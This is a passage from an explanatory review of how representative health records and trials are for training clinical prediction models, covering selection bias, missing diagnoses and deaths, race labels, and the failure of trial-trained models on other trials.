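Liu, Rizzo and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, built a system called Trial Pathfinder and applied it to the records of 61,094 patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer. For each of ten completed trials, they selected patients who had received one of the treatments compared, applied the trial's entry rules and adjusted for recorded differences between the treatment groups. They then calculated the hazard ratio, which is the death rate under the new treatment divided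 by the death rate under the comparison. By repeating the calculation with different combinations of rules, they estimated how much each rule affected this ratio.

Many common eligibility rules, including several based on laboratory values, hardly changed the hazard ratio. When the researchers relaxed the rules according to these estimates, the number of eligible patients more than doubled on average and the hazard ratio fell by an average of 0.05, a slightly larger apparent benefit. The fall is weak evidence of a larger benefit, since the researchers had used the hazard ratio to decide which rules to keep. The more useful result is that many more patients could enter without the apparent benefit shrinking.

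Orcutt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients using machine learning-based trial emulations*, used a framework called TrialTranslator to emulate 11 landmark trials in four common advanced cancers. They first trained models to predict each patient's risk of death from the records. Then they selected patients who had received the treatments being compared and met the key entry rules, divided them into low, medium and high risk, and repeated the trial's comparison within each group. Patients at low and medium risk survived about as long as trial participants and gained about as much from treatment. Those at high risk died sooner and gained less.

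The results are compatible because Trial Pathfinder averaged over everyone the looser rules admitted. If treatment adds four months of life for two-thirds of patients and one month for the rest, the three-month average doesn't show that a third of them gained little. TrialTranslator also shows that entry rules are only part of the problem. Its high-risk patients already met the main rules, so relaxing those rules would not by itself make trial participants more like them. Such patients may still be left out because doctors don't offer trials to people who look frail, or because very ill patients don't want the extra visits.

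Sicker patients could gain fewer months partly because their survival without the drug is shorter, even if the drug's relative effect is the same. Suppose a drug has a hazard ratio of 0.7 in everyone, and death rates stay constant over time. Median survival then rises from 20 months to 28.6 in healthier patients, a gain of 8.6 months, but only from 7 months to 10 in sicker ones, a gain of 3. Applying the trial's relative effect to each patient's own baseline risk would predict both gains correctly, but adding the trial's average gain in months to everyone's survival would not.

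Both studies use records in which doctors chose the treatments, so confounding by indication may remain. If doctors gave the newer drug mainly to the fitter of their frail patients, Trial Pathfinder would overstate the drug's benefit in the people whom trials exclude. Patients who were too ill for any cancer drug, or who never reached a cancer clinic, are missing from both comparisons.

### Who is missing from records

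People enter routine records when they receive care, which in many countries depends on money. According to the US Census Bureau, about 27 million Americans, or 8% of the population, had no health insurance at any point in 2024. Hospitals still create records for uninsured people who arrive by ambulance, so Cosmos, unlike a claims database, includes some of them. But they may appear mainly when they are in crisis, without the years of routine visits that a model could have used to predict it.

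A 2026 review of 53 foundation models trained on health records, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, found that 79% of their datasets were American. By contrast, in the FDA's 2025 figures for new drugs, 80% of participants in the cancer trials, and in those for heart, blood, kidney and hormone diseases, lived outside the United States. The trials may therefore match a patient in Poland or South Korea better on country than the records do, although they match worse on age and other illnesses. A model trained on records from a country where insurance decides who gets a scan would also learn patterns of care that may not hold where everyone is covered.

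The same review found no model pretrained only on children's data, partly because of which models it counted. *TEDDY* (2026), a paediatric foundation model trained on histories of diagnosis codes, appeared in July, after the review's search. To compare ways of coding records, Guo and colleagues trained models on data from a children's hospital in Toronto. In 2022, Zeng, Linwood and Liu had already published a transformer, the type of network behind most of these models, pretrained on children's insurance claims. Larger general models have begun to include children too. Epic added 49 million patients under 18 when it built the second version of Curiosity, and Nagarathnam and colleagues report that the records of 14 million of them include their birth. Including children does not guarantee accurate predictions for them. Some trials also include children. The largest set of trials in the FDA's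 2025 report enrolled 4,510 infants to test an antibody against a respiratory virus.

Some patients in England are missing from research data because they have opted out of the use of their confidential records for research and planning. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports that 5.62% had done so by 31 May 2026. In its survey, 27% of respondents believed they had opted out, which means many people are in the data without knowing it. Of those who said they had opted out, 83% used the health service's app, compared with 74% of all respondents. They do not seem to avoid care, though many of them may never actually have opted out.

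Opt-outs come in bursts that follow the news. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a plan to collect family doctors' records pushed the opt-out rate from below 1% to above 5% in 2021. About 60,000 more people, only about 0.1% of England's population, opted out over four months in 2026. The minister responsible linked this rise to press interest in Palantir, the American software company behind a new data platform for the health service.

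A loss of this size limits how far any average can shift. If 10% of the whole population has an illness but only 8% of those who opt out have it, 10.1% of the remaining records will show it. Even if nobody who opted out had the illness, the figure would be 10.6%. The risk of bias is greater in places or groups where opting out is common. Tazare et al. (2024), in *NHS national data opt outs*, broke the national figures down by age, sex, region and area deprivation, but not by illness, so the figures can't show directly whether people who opt out are healthier or sicker than those who don't.

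Other patients are lost when researchers join datasets. At a conference of HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, a team described linking 17 long-running British studies to health service records in England (HDR UK, 2025). The team matched 250,535 of the 299,976 participants whose data it had permission to link, or 83.5%, and the rate in individual studies ranged from 72.3% to 99.4%. Some unmatched participants lived in other parts of the UK or had opted out, and for others the standard matching procedure failed. People who move often or whose names have several spellings are presumably harder to match.

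### Volunteers

Volunteer cohorts hold rich data and are as large as record collections, but like trials they include only people who consent. UK Biobank, the best known, invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 and enrolled some 500,000, or 5.5%. Researchers then linked the volunteers to their medical records. Delphi, the disease-prediction model that Ma and colleagues compared with ReClaim, was trained on data from about 400,000 of these volunteers.

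*Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants With Those of the General Population* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) found that UK Biobank volunteers lived in less deprived areas than the general population and were less likely to smoke or be obese. At ages 70 to 74, their death rate was 46% lower than the general population's among men and 56% lower among women. A model that learned the volunteers' death rates without correction would predict roughly half the true risk for an average person of that age. A large dataset with few exclusion criteria can therefore still have healthier participants than many trials.

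### Cosmos, MarketScan and Foresight

The three largest efforts cover different populations, and their reported totals are hard to compare. Comet, the first version of Curiosity, was trained on part of Cosmos; ReClaim was trained on MarketScan, a commercial database of American insurance claims; and Foresight was trained on the records of England's National Health Service (NHS).

| | Epic Cosmos | MarketScan | England's Foresight |
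|---|---|---|---|
| How people enter | Care at a health system that uses Epic's software and shares its data | Membership of an insurance plan whose claims reach the database, mostly through an employer | Use of the national health service |
| People in the source | More than 300 million, from 310 health systems | More than 200 million | About 57 million |
| People used in training | 118 million (Comet); 172 million (Curiosity) | 118 million | 51 million, by the team's own poster |
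| Years used | 2012–2025 (Comet) | 2008–2022 | 2018–2022 |
| Likely gaps | People with little care or care only elsewhere | The uninsured; people between jobs | People outside the health service; failed matches between datasets |
| Published accuracy | Yes | Yes | None |

The American totals count everyone who appeared at any time over many years, including people who have since died, moved away or changed insurers. A source with 300 million patients therefore doesn't necessarily cover nearly nine in ten of the country's roughly 340 million people. The totals also count people with very short records, such as someone who visited an Epic hospital once in 2014, whose data contributes almost nothing to the model's training.

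Cleaning the data reduces coverage further. Waxler and colleagues trained and tested Comet on a filtered part of Cosmos with 118 million patient records and 8.5 billion of the database's 16.3 billion visits and other contacts. The final training set of Ma and colleagues also held 118 million people, from more than 200 million enrollees. Filters often remove records too short or patchy to learn from. This is sensible for training, but it works like eligibility criteria and tends to exclude people who seldom see a doctor. Comparing the whole source with the census cannot show how representative the patients are after filtering.

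Most of the insurance in MarketScan comes from employers, so the database covers workers and their families best and has much less data on older people. The 86-year-old whom trials exclude is therefore probably better represented in Cosmos, but a worker who sees doctors at four unconnected clinics may have a fuller history in MarketScan.

Foresight comes closest to covering a whole population. The developers' abstract for the 2025 conference lists eight linked national datasets, covering family doctor and hospital records, deaths, and COVID-19 tests and vaccinations. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* puts the number of people at 57 million, while *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events. That is about 255 events per patient, against about 970 for Comet, although the two teams may count events differently. In King's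 College London's announcement of the project, Richard Dobson, who co-leads the research, called the pilot's data "broad but shallow" and said the team would like to add doctors' notes, blood tests and scans.

Nobody outside the project can yet say what that breadth achieved. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that NHS England halted the work in June 2025 after a committee of family doctors objected. The committee said nobody had told it that records collected for COVID-19 research were being used to train an AI model. That October, the developers wrote that the pause had left them without quantitative results to present. They had planned to test predictions of hospital admission and death within 30 days.

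The developers posted a paper in August 2026. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), it contains no results from the secure system because the team had not asked for any to be checked for release before the pause. medConfidential campaigns on medical privacy and is scathing about the project, but the developers' own statement agrees that the results are missing. The model with the most complete coverage therefore has no published accuracy figures yet. In another article, *The Adolescent Health Study*, medConfidential notes that NHS England's page still described the project as paused after the paper appeared, and that the government had authorised wider use of the COVID-19 data during 2026. That authorisation could remove one obstacle.

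### How much a missing group distorts an average

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how coverage and selection combine in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* (2018). Let *f* be the share of the population that the data include. Let *R* be 1 for a person who is recorded and 0 for anyone else, and let *Y* be the quantity of interest, such as 1 for a person with diabetes and 0 for a person without. The average of *Y* among recorded people equals the average of *R* × *Y* over everybody, divided by *f*. Subtracting the true average leaves the covariance of *R* and *Y*, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(f(1 − f)). So:

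error = ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ ÷ f = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between being recorded and the quantity, and σ is the quantity's standard deviation. The formula holds exactly for any dataset, and the number of records affects it only through the share *f*.

Suppose 100 million of 300 million people are recorded, 10% of the population has an illness, and the correlation between being recorded and having the illness is 0.02. The standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The recorded fraction, f, is 1/3, so the square root of (1 − f) ÷ f is √2, or about 1.41. The error is then 0.02 × 1.41 × 0.3 = 0.0085, or 0.85 percentage points, so the rate in the records is 10.85% instead of 10%. A random sample of 1,250 people would have a typical error of the same size, since 0.3 ÷ √1,250 is also about 0.0085.

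In this example, a correlation of 0.02 between being ill and being recorded reflects a small difference in recording, with about 36.2% of ill people recorded against 33.0% of healthy people. The gap in real health records is probably wider, because ill people are more likely to seek care.

Coverage can matter much more than size. In the next table, the correlation stays at 0.02 and the prevalence at 10%, and only the share of people included changes. The first and last rows use the proportions of UK Biobank and Foresight. In reality, the correlation differs between datasets and between illnesses.

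| People in the data | Share of the population | Error | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million of 9.2 million | 5.5% | 2.5 points | about 145 |
| 100 million of 300 million | 33% | 0.85 points | 1,250 |
| 51 million of 57 million | 89% | 0.2 points | about 21,000 |

The English data contain half as many people as the American example, but their equivalent random sample is 17 times as large because so few people are missing. Actual correlations can be high enough to ruin a large dataset. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, applied the identity to an online survey with about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021 the survey overstated the share of American adults vaccinated against COVID-19 by 17 percentage points and was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people.

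### Why prediction may suffer less

The identity concerns averages over a population, whereas a clinical model estimates the risk of a person with a given history. If that history explains why ill people are recorded more often, their over-recording is only a covariate shift and does not harm a flexible model. For example, in a population of 10,000, 2,000 people might have heart disease and a 10% yearly risk of stroke, while the other 8,000 have a 2% risk. If the records include 60% of those with heart disease and 30% of the rest, regardless of who later has a stroke, they contain 1,200 people with 120 strokes and 2,400 people with 48. The average risk in the records is 4.7%, compared with 3.6% in the population. But the risks within the two groups are still 10% and 2%, so a model that includes heart disease as an input predicts correctly for both.

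The trouble starts when selection depends on the outcome even among people with the same history. Suppose people without heart disease are twice as likely to be in the data if they have a stroke, because the stroke is what brings them to a hospital. The records now include 60% of the 160 who have a stroke and 30% of the 7,840 who do not, which makes 96 strokes among 2,448 people, or 3.9%. The model predicts nearly double the true risk. In general, for patients with a given history:

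odds in the records = true odds × (share recorded among those with the outcome ÷ share recorded among those without it)

Filtering records can cause the same error in the other direction. If developers keep only patients with a visit in each of the following two years, they remove many of those who die, and the model underestimates the risk of death.

A foundation model that takes in ten years of diagnoses, prescriptions and visits has a better chance of accounting for selection than a formula with five variables, which is an argument for these models. They account for selection least well among people who seldom see a doctor, because their histories are short. Meng's identity also applies within each group of patients with the same history. If the records include only 5% of a group with a 10% risk, a correlation of 0.02 within that group produces an error of 2.6 points, three times as large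 as in the example with 100 million people.

UK Biobank's volunteers are unusual, so the cohort can be used to test whether associations found in an unrepresentative group also hold in the general population. In *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank against representative, general population based studies with conventional response rates*, Batty, Gale and colleagues (2020) compared it with 18 surveys of the general population in England and Scotland. Risk factors such as smoking had broadly similar associations with death in both, although the volunteers' overall death rates were far lower. This supports the view that associations can generalise from an unrepresentative cohort for some strong, well-measured risk factors.

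Some relationships seen among study volunteers do not hold in the wider population. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) used census data to check 21 associations between personal characteristics and found substantial distortion. Older volunteers reported better health than younger ones, the reverse of the pattern in the census. Weighting the volunteers to match the census removed 87% of the bias on average. This correction was possible because the census had collected the same information from people who never joined. No comparable survey exists for most diagnoses and test results in a hospital's records.

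## What records leave out or get wrong

A patient's record in the training data can omit illnesses, tests and even the patient's death. Trial staff check every participant for the outcome on the same schedule, so any delay in finding it is about the same in both treatment groups. Clinics have no such schedule. Sunog, Magdamo and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating Primary Care Indications to Improve the Quality of Electronic Health Record Data* that a study of records therefore estimates the risk that someone records a disease, which can differ from the risk of having it. A foundation model trained on these records has the same limit because it learns to predict what gets recorded. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) warns that pretraining on raw records without modelling their gaps can build old documentation habits into the model.

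### Care received elsewhere

An American hospital's records mostly cover the care it provided. *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this leaves out. The researchers linked the health records of adults in OneFlorida+, a research network, to claims from Florida Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The claims list visits to any provider that Medicaid paid. For each patient, the researchers averaged the share of outpatient visits and the share of hospital admissions that appeared in the health records. If the records showed two of a patient's ten outpatient visits and their only admission, the patient would score (20% + 100%) ÷ 2 = 60%. A patient with the same outpatient visits but no admissions would score 20%.

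The average patient scored 20%, even though the researchers excluded patients with no captured visits. More than nine in ten scored below 50%. Earlier studies had found averages of 27% in Massachusetts and 26% in North Carolina.

Records that miss visits also miss diagnoses. Lee and colleagues calculated the Charlson index, a score of serious illnesses in which a past heart attack counts for one point, from health records alone and from health records combined with claims. The score from health records alone was 2.24 points too low for patients with less than 10% of their care on record, and 0.34 points too low for those with at least 80%.

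Such gaps distort predictions for healthy people too. Suppose 100 people have heart disease and a 20% risk of a heart attack, and 900 have no heart disease and a 2% risk. If half of the heart disease diagnoses are recorded only at another hospital, 950 people appear not to have it, and 28 of them have a heart attack. A model trained on these records gives all 950 a risk of 2.9%, which is too high for the 900 and far too low for the other 50.

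Missing visits also hide the order in which illnesses developed. In *Observed, Curated, Reused*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) kept only a quarter of the visits in MIMIC-IV, a research dataset from a Boston hospital. Both diagnoses were still detectable for 79.4% of diagnosis pairs, but the share of pairs whose order could be determined fell from 76.8% to 12.9%. When they instead removed whole patients until the same amount of data was left, both diagnoses were still detectable for 91.9% of pairs. Curiosity and similar models learn from the order of events, so they may learn more about how one illness follows another from complete histories of fewer patients than from partial histories of more patients.

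The Florida figures are probably worse than those for Cosmos, which merges records across health systems, or MarketScan, which includes claims from any provider.

### Tests ordered on suspicion

Doctors order most tests because they suspect something, so an order is a clue to the patient's condition. In the hospital data behind *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding* (2026), blood sodium values were missing for about 7% of patient-days and arterial oxygen saturation values for over 88%. According to *Medical world models in healthcare*, a study of 272 common laboratory tests at two hospitals found that, for 86% of the tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with survival. Curiosity's token for taking a sample can therefore raise a patient's predicted risk before any result exists.

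This helps prediction as long as doctors keep ordering tests for the same reasons. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that starts requiring nurses to tick a box for routine checks. A tick that used to show a nurse's concern would then show only that the nurse followed the rule, and a model that relied on it would need retraining.

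Some developers ignore missing test results or assume they would have been normal. *Potential source of bias in AI models*, a paper on lactate tests in patients with sepsis, cites a 2017 review in which 49 of 107 risk prediction tools did not account for missing data. If doctors test one group less often, replacing its missing results with normal values makes that group look healthier than it is.

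To find out how much illness goes unrecorded, researchers need test results from people whose doctors had no particular reason to test them. UK Biobank has these because it took blood from its volunteers at enrolment. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared the results with the medical records of 186,449 participants.

| | Diabetes | Chronic kidney disease | Anaemia |
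|---|---|---|---|
| People with a blood value in the disease range but no diagnosis or treatment on record | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of these who had a record within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Share who had a record within a year of a first abnormal result in primary care | 81% | 37% | 38% |

The last row shows that too little testing is only part of the explanation. Doctors often had an abnormal kidney or haemoglobin result and still entered no diagnosis. Diabetes care follows a fairly fixed routine of tests, prescriptions and reviews, each of which can leave an entry. Mild anaemia or a modest loss of kidney function may lead only to another test. Models trained on diagnosis codes are therefore likely to be more reliable for diseases whose care follows a set routine than for those that doctors manage case by case.

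A single abnormal value doesn't establish a diagnosis, though, and a doctor may reasonably leave a borderline result uncoded. When UK Biobank retested some participants a few years later, only 26% of those with unrecorded anaemia-range values were still in that range. The 62% figure therefore overstates how much lasting anaemia the records missed. For kidney disease, 70% were still in the range, but that comparison included only 61 people.

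Jeong and colleagues also trained models to choose which undiagnosed people a clinic should test. Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with disease-range values than models trained on the blood results. Both used the same patient information and the same method, an ensemble of decision trees. The researchers did not test a foundation model, but one pretrained on diagnosis codes would learn from the same incomplete labels.

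Late diagnosis also makes forecasting look easier than it is. Of the participants whose first diabetes record came in the year after enrolment, 48% already had a diabetes-range value at enrolment. A model that "predicts" diabetes in these people is detecting signs of a disease they already have. This may be useful to a clinic, but it is little evidence that the model can predict disease in people who are still healthy.

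### Deaths outside hospital

Records may omit even deaths, which seem harder to overlook than anaemia. Nagarathnam and colleagues write that Cosmos consistently includes only deaths inside a health facility, and that others may be missing unless somebody reports them.

Sunog and colleagues matched patients with type 2 diabetes at a Massachusetts health system to the state's death register. Among 3,638 patients in the register, the hospital records were missing 25.6% of deaths for those with a primary care doctor in the same system and 42.9% for those without one. If both groups had a true yearly risk of death of 10%, the records would show 7.4% for patients with a doctor in the system and 5.7% for the others.

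Patients without a primary care doctor in the system died at about twice the rate of Massachusetts residents of the same age, probably because many of them came only for specialist treatment of severe illness. The records missed the most deaths in this group, which was also the most likely to die. Curiosity's AUROC of 0.92 for death within a year of an outpatient visit was measured against documented deaths, so it does not show how well the model identifies people who die at home.

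Two hospital systems may have different records of the same patients. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region*, studied 904,581 people who had used two health systems in the same region. The two systems and the Social Security Administration's national death file together listed 19,691 deaths, but only 209 appeared in all three. One system alone accounted for 54% of the total. Some patients had stopped visiting the other system years before they died, but Wang and colleagues do not think this explains the whole difference.

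### Codes written for payment

Diagnosis codes serve partly to justify bills. A doctor who orders a breathing test for suspected asthma may enter asthma as the reason, and the code can remain after the test rules asthma out. Developers often guard against this by requiring more than one code. When Nagarathnam and colleagues tested predictions of asthma, they counted patients as having it only if they had codes from two outpatient visits, or from one emergency or hospital visit. That rule removes many false cases, but it also drops people with asthma who made one outpatient visit and didn't return.

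Codes for a chronic illness also tend to reappear at visit after visit. In *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale*, Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues (2025) show that these repeats inflate a model's scores if the test does not separate new illnesses from old ones. A model that copied last year's diabetes code into next year would usually be right without predicting any new illness. Rajamohan and colleagues discouraged their model from relying on repeats and tested it on new cases of dementia and knee osteoarthritis.

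The best-known failure of this kind came from using cost as a measure of need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for extra support. It scored patients by their predicted cost. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the algorithm gave them lower scores. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

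An accurate forecast of costs would have had the same effect, because the mistake was choosing costs as the outcome to predict. Foundation models make it easy to predict a different outcome, but a hospital that ranks patients by expected admissions could repeat the mistake if some groups have trouble getting admitted. Replacing costs with diagnoses helps only to the extent that doctors diagnose every group equally well.

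### Race and ethnicity

Checking for such gaps requires knowing which group each patient belongs to. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked the primary care records of 5.86 million Americans to their answers in Census Bureau surveys. Race and ethnicity were missing from the health records for 19.3% of these patients. The missing share was 17.7% for white patients, 35.2% for Asian patients and 39.1% for Pacific Islanders. Among patients with an entry in both sources, the two entries differed for 8.0%.

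Some of these errors come from how clinics collect race and ethnicity data. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* describes clerks who judged a patient's race by surname or appearance. Ouyang and colleagues found 135,810 patients who were listed as non-Hispanic in their health records but as Hispanic in the census. Ten of the 1,290 practices accounted for 28% of these patients, possibly because those ten had no field for ethnicity.

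Errors in these race labels can hide real differences in health. Pacific Islanders had a rate of type 2 diabetes 1.4 percentage points higher than white patients when grouped by the labels in their health records, but 5.5 points higher when grouped by the census labels. An audit of a prediction model could miss a gap in the same way if it relied on the health-record labels. The census is also an imperfect standard, since 5.1% of people who answered two of its surveys within a few years gave different answers.

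Race is one of Curiosity's inputs, but it is unspecified for 25.8 million of the 191 million patients in the dataset. The developers' figures include only the first race each patient lists. The model may also learn from "unspecified", because clinics that fail to ask about race may differ from others in their patients and practices.

### When a model recognises the source

A model trained on several kinds of records can learn where an entry came from. Delphi, trained on data from UK Biobank volunteers, used hospital records, family doctors' records, disease and death registers and the volunteers' own reports, but not every source was available for every person. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Delphi, reports that the model learned this pattern. For diseases that appear only in hospital records,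 it predicted rates about ten times as high, on average, for people who already had another hospital entry as for people who had none.

Septicaemia, a life-threatening reaction to infection in the blood, is one example. Hospitals supply 93% of its diagnoses in the data, and Delphi predicted it at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital record as for people without one. Part of this difference is real, because people who have been in hospital are sicker on average. But if a volunteer's hospital records were never linked, Delphi would treat that person like someone who had never been admitted. Relying on whether hospital records are present improves Delphi's scores when it is tested on other volunteers from the same collection, because their records have the same gaps.

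In *Capturing clinical heterogeneity*, a review of computer methods for sorting patients into types, Long (2026) warns that groups found in claims or health records may reflect where the data came from instead of real differences in illness. For example, two apparent types of heart failure could be two hospitals' ways of coding the same condition.

### Equal illness, unequal detection

Such faults are hard to find from the records alone. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might both have a true disease rate of 20%, but doctors detect 90% of the cases in one group and 60% in the other, perhaps because the second group has shorter appointments and fewer tests.

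| | Detection 90% | Detection 60% |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 200 | 200 |
| Cases in the records | 180 | 120 |
| Cases nobody has recorded | 20 | 80 |
| Average risk from a model that matches the records | 18% | 12% |
| Average patient passes a 15% threshold for follow-up | Yes | No |

The model directs follow-up to the group where doctors have missed 20 cases and away from the group where they have missed 80. Removing group membership from the inputs might not help, because the model could infer it from the number of visits and tests.

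A developer who tests this model on other patients from the same records will find it perfectly calibrated, because it predicts 180 and 120 cases in the two groups and the records show the same numbers. A model that gave the true risk of 20% to both groups would appear to overstate the second group's risk by two-thirds, and the developer would probably reject it. Jeong and colleagues found a similar problem in real data. Among their decision-tree models for anaemia, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose haemoglobin was already low.

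The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it can fail to reveal underestimated risk even when the predictions are tested against true disease status. In a simulation in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026), a model trained on incomplete diagnoses had the same AUROC in the underserved group, 0.71, as a model trained on perfect data. But the disease was a third more common in that group than the first model predicted.

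More records of the same kind would only make the recorded rate more precise. That rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of cases that doctors detect, so a recorded 12% could mean a true rate of 12% if doctors detect every case, 20% if they detect 60%, or 40% if they detect 30%. Testing 500 randomly chosen people from the second group, whether or not they seemed ill, would give an estimate near 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 16.5% to 23.5%, which is enough to rule out 12%.

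Illness is sometimes detected better in less advantaged groups. In UK Biobank, people with unrecorded anaemia were 11 percentage points more likely to have it recorded within five years if they lived in the most deprived areas rather than the least deprived. Non-white participants were 14 points more likely than white participants to have it recorded, and differences in severity did not explain either gap. A developer who assumed that records always understate illness among the poor, and adjusted the model upwards for them, would have made these predictions worse.

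This fault doesn't affect every use of a model. A manager predicting how many patients will arrive with a diagnosis next year needs the recorded rate, so 12% is the right answer. The harm comes from using the same number to decide who is healthy enough to leave alone.

### What can be repaired

Linking health records to insurance claims adds visits and diagnoses from other providers, at least for periods when the patient had insurance. The 80 missing cases in the example would appear in the claims if another hospital had diagnosed them, but not if nobody had tested those patients.

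Death registers can supply many death dates missing from hospital records. *Optimizing the Retrieval of the Vital Status of Cancer Patients* reports that a French cancer centre doubled the number of death dates in its data by matching patients exactly to a public list of deaths, and tripled it by allowing for small differences in names. But registers can also be incomplete or wrong. The American Social Security file lost about 4.2 million deaths in 2011, when a policy change removed those that came from state records. Wang and colleagues also found that 8% of the deaths they linked from it belonged to patients with hospital visits more than a year after their recorded death, so either the file or the link was wrong. Linking only some patients can bias a model as well. TriNetX, the commercial platform, has better coverage of deaths outside hospital for only a subset of its patients, so a model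 could predict higher mortality for them just because their deaths are better recorded.

In a chart review, clinicians read the full notes and decide whether the patient had the disease. They can remove codes that a doctor entered only to justify a test, and add diagnoses that appear in the notes but not in the codes. Many diagnoses can be missed. Sunog and colleagues cite a review of methods for finding dementia in health records. The methods detected between 8% and 79% of the cases that expert examination or chart review had identified. Reading charts is slow, but a random sample from each group is enough to estimate how many documented cases the codes miss. Chart review cannot reveal an illness that no doctor noticed.

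A continuity filter keeps only patients who get enough of their care within the system. Lee and colleagues found that a continuity score of 30% was enough for the health records to agree acceptably with the fuller data on 42 common illnesses and medicines. Only about 24% of their Florida patients reached that score. The share was 28% among Black patients, 25% among white patients and 17% among Hispanic patients. Among privately insured patients in Louisiana, Hispanic patients had the highest share, so a developer cannot assume that the filter will remove the most patients from the same groups everywhere.

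Hospitals without linked claims have to guess whose records are complete. Lee and colleagues trained a model to do this. Among patients whose records were complete enough, it wrongly rejected 60% of Hispanic patients and 35% of white patients. A fairness correction nearly closed the gap, changing the rates to 46% and 50%, but partly by rejecting more white patients. The model also cannot reliably tell a person who gets care elsewhere from a healthy person who seldom needs a doctor, so a filter based on it would tend to exclude healthy people too.

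When Sunog and colleagues kept only the tenth of patients with the most visits, the share of missing deaths fell to 25%, but the remaining patients died at well above the state's rate. Keeping patients with a primary care doctor in the system left a similar share of deaths missing, and their death rates closely matched the state's. That filter excludes people who come only for specialist care, many of them severely ill. These filters make the data more accurate by narrowing the population the data describe.

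Developers can also mark missing observation explicitly. A token for "no events seen" lets a model distinguish a gap in the record from a normal result, and markers for the start and end of insurance would show when a gap is informative. Curiosity's time tokens provide only some of this information. Statistical corrections can go further by estimating the missed diagnoses. In the simulation of unequal diagnosis, actual cases in the underserved group exceeded predicted cases by 33% without this correction and by 20% with it.

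The only way to find illness that no doctor has looked for is to test people who have no apparent reason to be tested. UK Biobank did this on a large scale, but its volunteers were healthier than the general population. A health system could instead offer the tests to a random sample of its patients, including those who rarely visit, though it would still have to persuade them to come.

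## What comparisons with trial-based models show

Hardly anyone has trained the same kind of model on trial participants and on ordinary patients and then tested both on a third group. Most of the available studies make related comparisons, such as between one trial and another, or between two types of model trained on the same records. They all concern prediction, not treatment effects, even when they predict how patients will fare on a drug.

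### Models that failed outside their own trial

*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) used data from five trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The trials enrolled people aged 12 to 81 at 194 sites on four continents, and 1,513 of them had symptom scores at the start and after four weeks. One trial enrolled people in their first episode, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers. The researchers trained an elastic net, a regression that shrinks the weight of unhelpful predictors towards zero, to predict which patients would be in remission at four weeks. It had 217 inputs, including psychiatric history, blood tests and the assigned treatment.

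They scored each model by balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of remitting patients and the percentage of non-remitting patients that it classifies correctly. Guessing scores 50%. About a third of the patients remitted, so a model that predicted that no one would remit would be right for 66% of patients, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50% (the average of 0% and 100%).

| Test patients | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Results above chance |
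|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients used for training | 72% | 66–77% | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 60% | 56–67% | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 54% | 48–61% | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 54% | 50–58% | 2 of 5 |

Two-thirds of the fall from 72% to 54% happens within a single trial, so that part can't be due to which patients the trial excluded. The models had fitted chance patterns in the data. Two of the trials, one of 99 older adults and one of 182 teenagers, had fewer patients than the models had inputs. *Why Validation Matters* (Chekroud, 2018), an earlier analysis of five trials that used a different measure of improvement, reported accuracy as high as 100% on the training patients and between 48.9% and 58.7% on a trial left out of training.

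The rest of the fall, from 60% to 54%, comes from testing the models on another trial, and it removes more than half of their modest advantage over guessing. These trials tested similar drugs, used the same symptom scale and were funded by the same company, so an ordinary clinic would probably differ from any of them more than they differ from each other. A 60% score in one trial would therefore be a poor reason for a hospital to buy a model.

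The last row of the table weakens the case for broad data. Models trained on four trials, with up to 1,414 patients of very different ages and stages of illness, did no better than models trained on one. The same was true of random forests, which can pick up complicated combinations of traits, so variety among patients was evidently not enough to improve performance.

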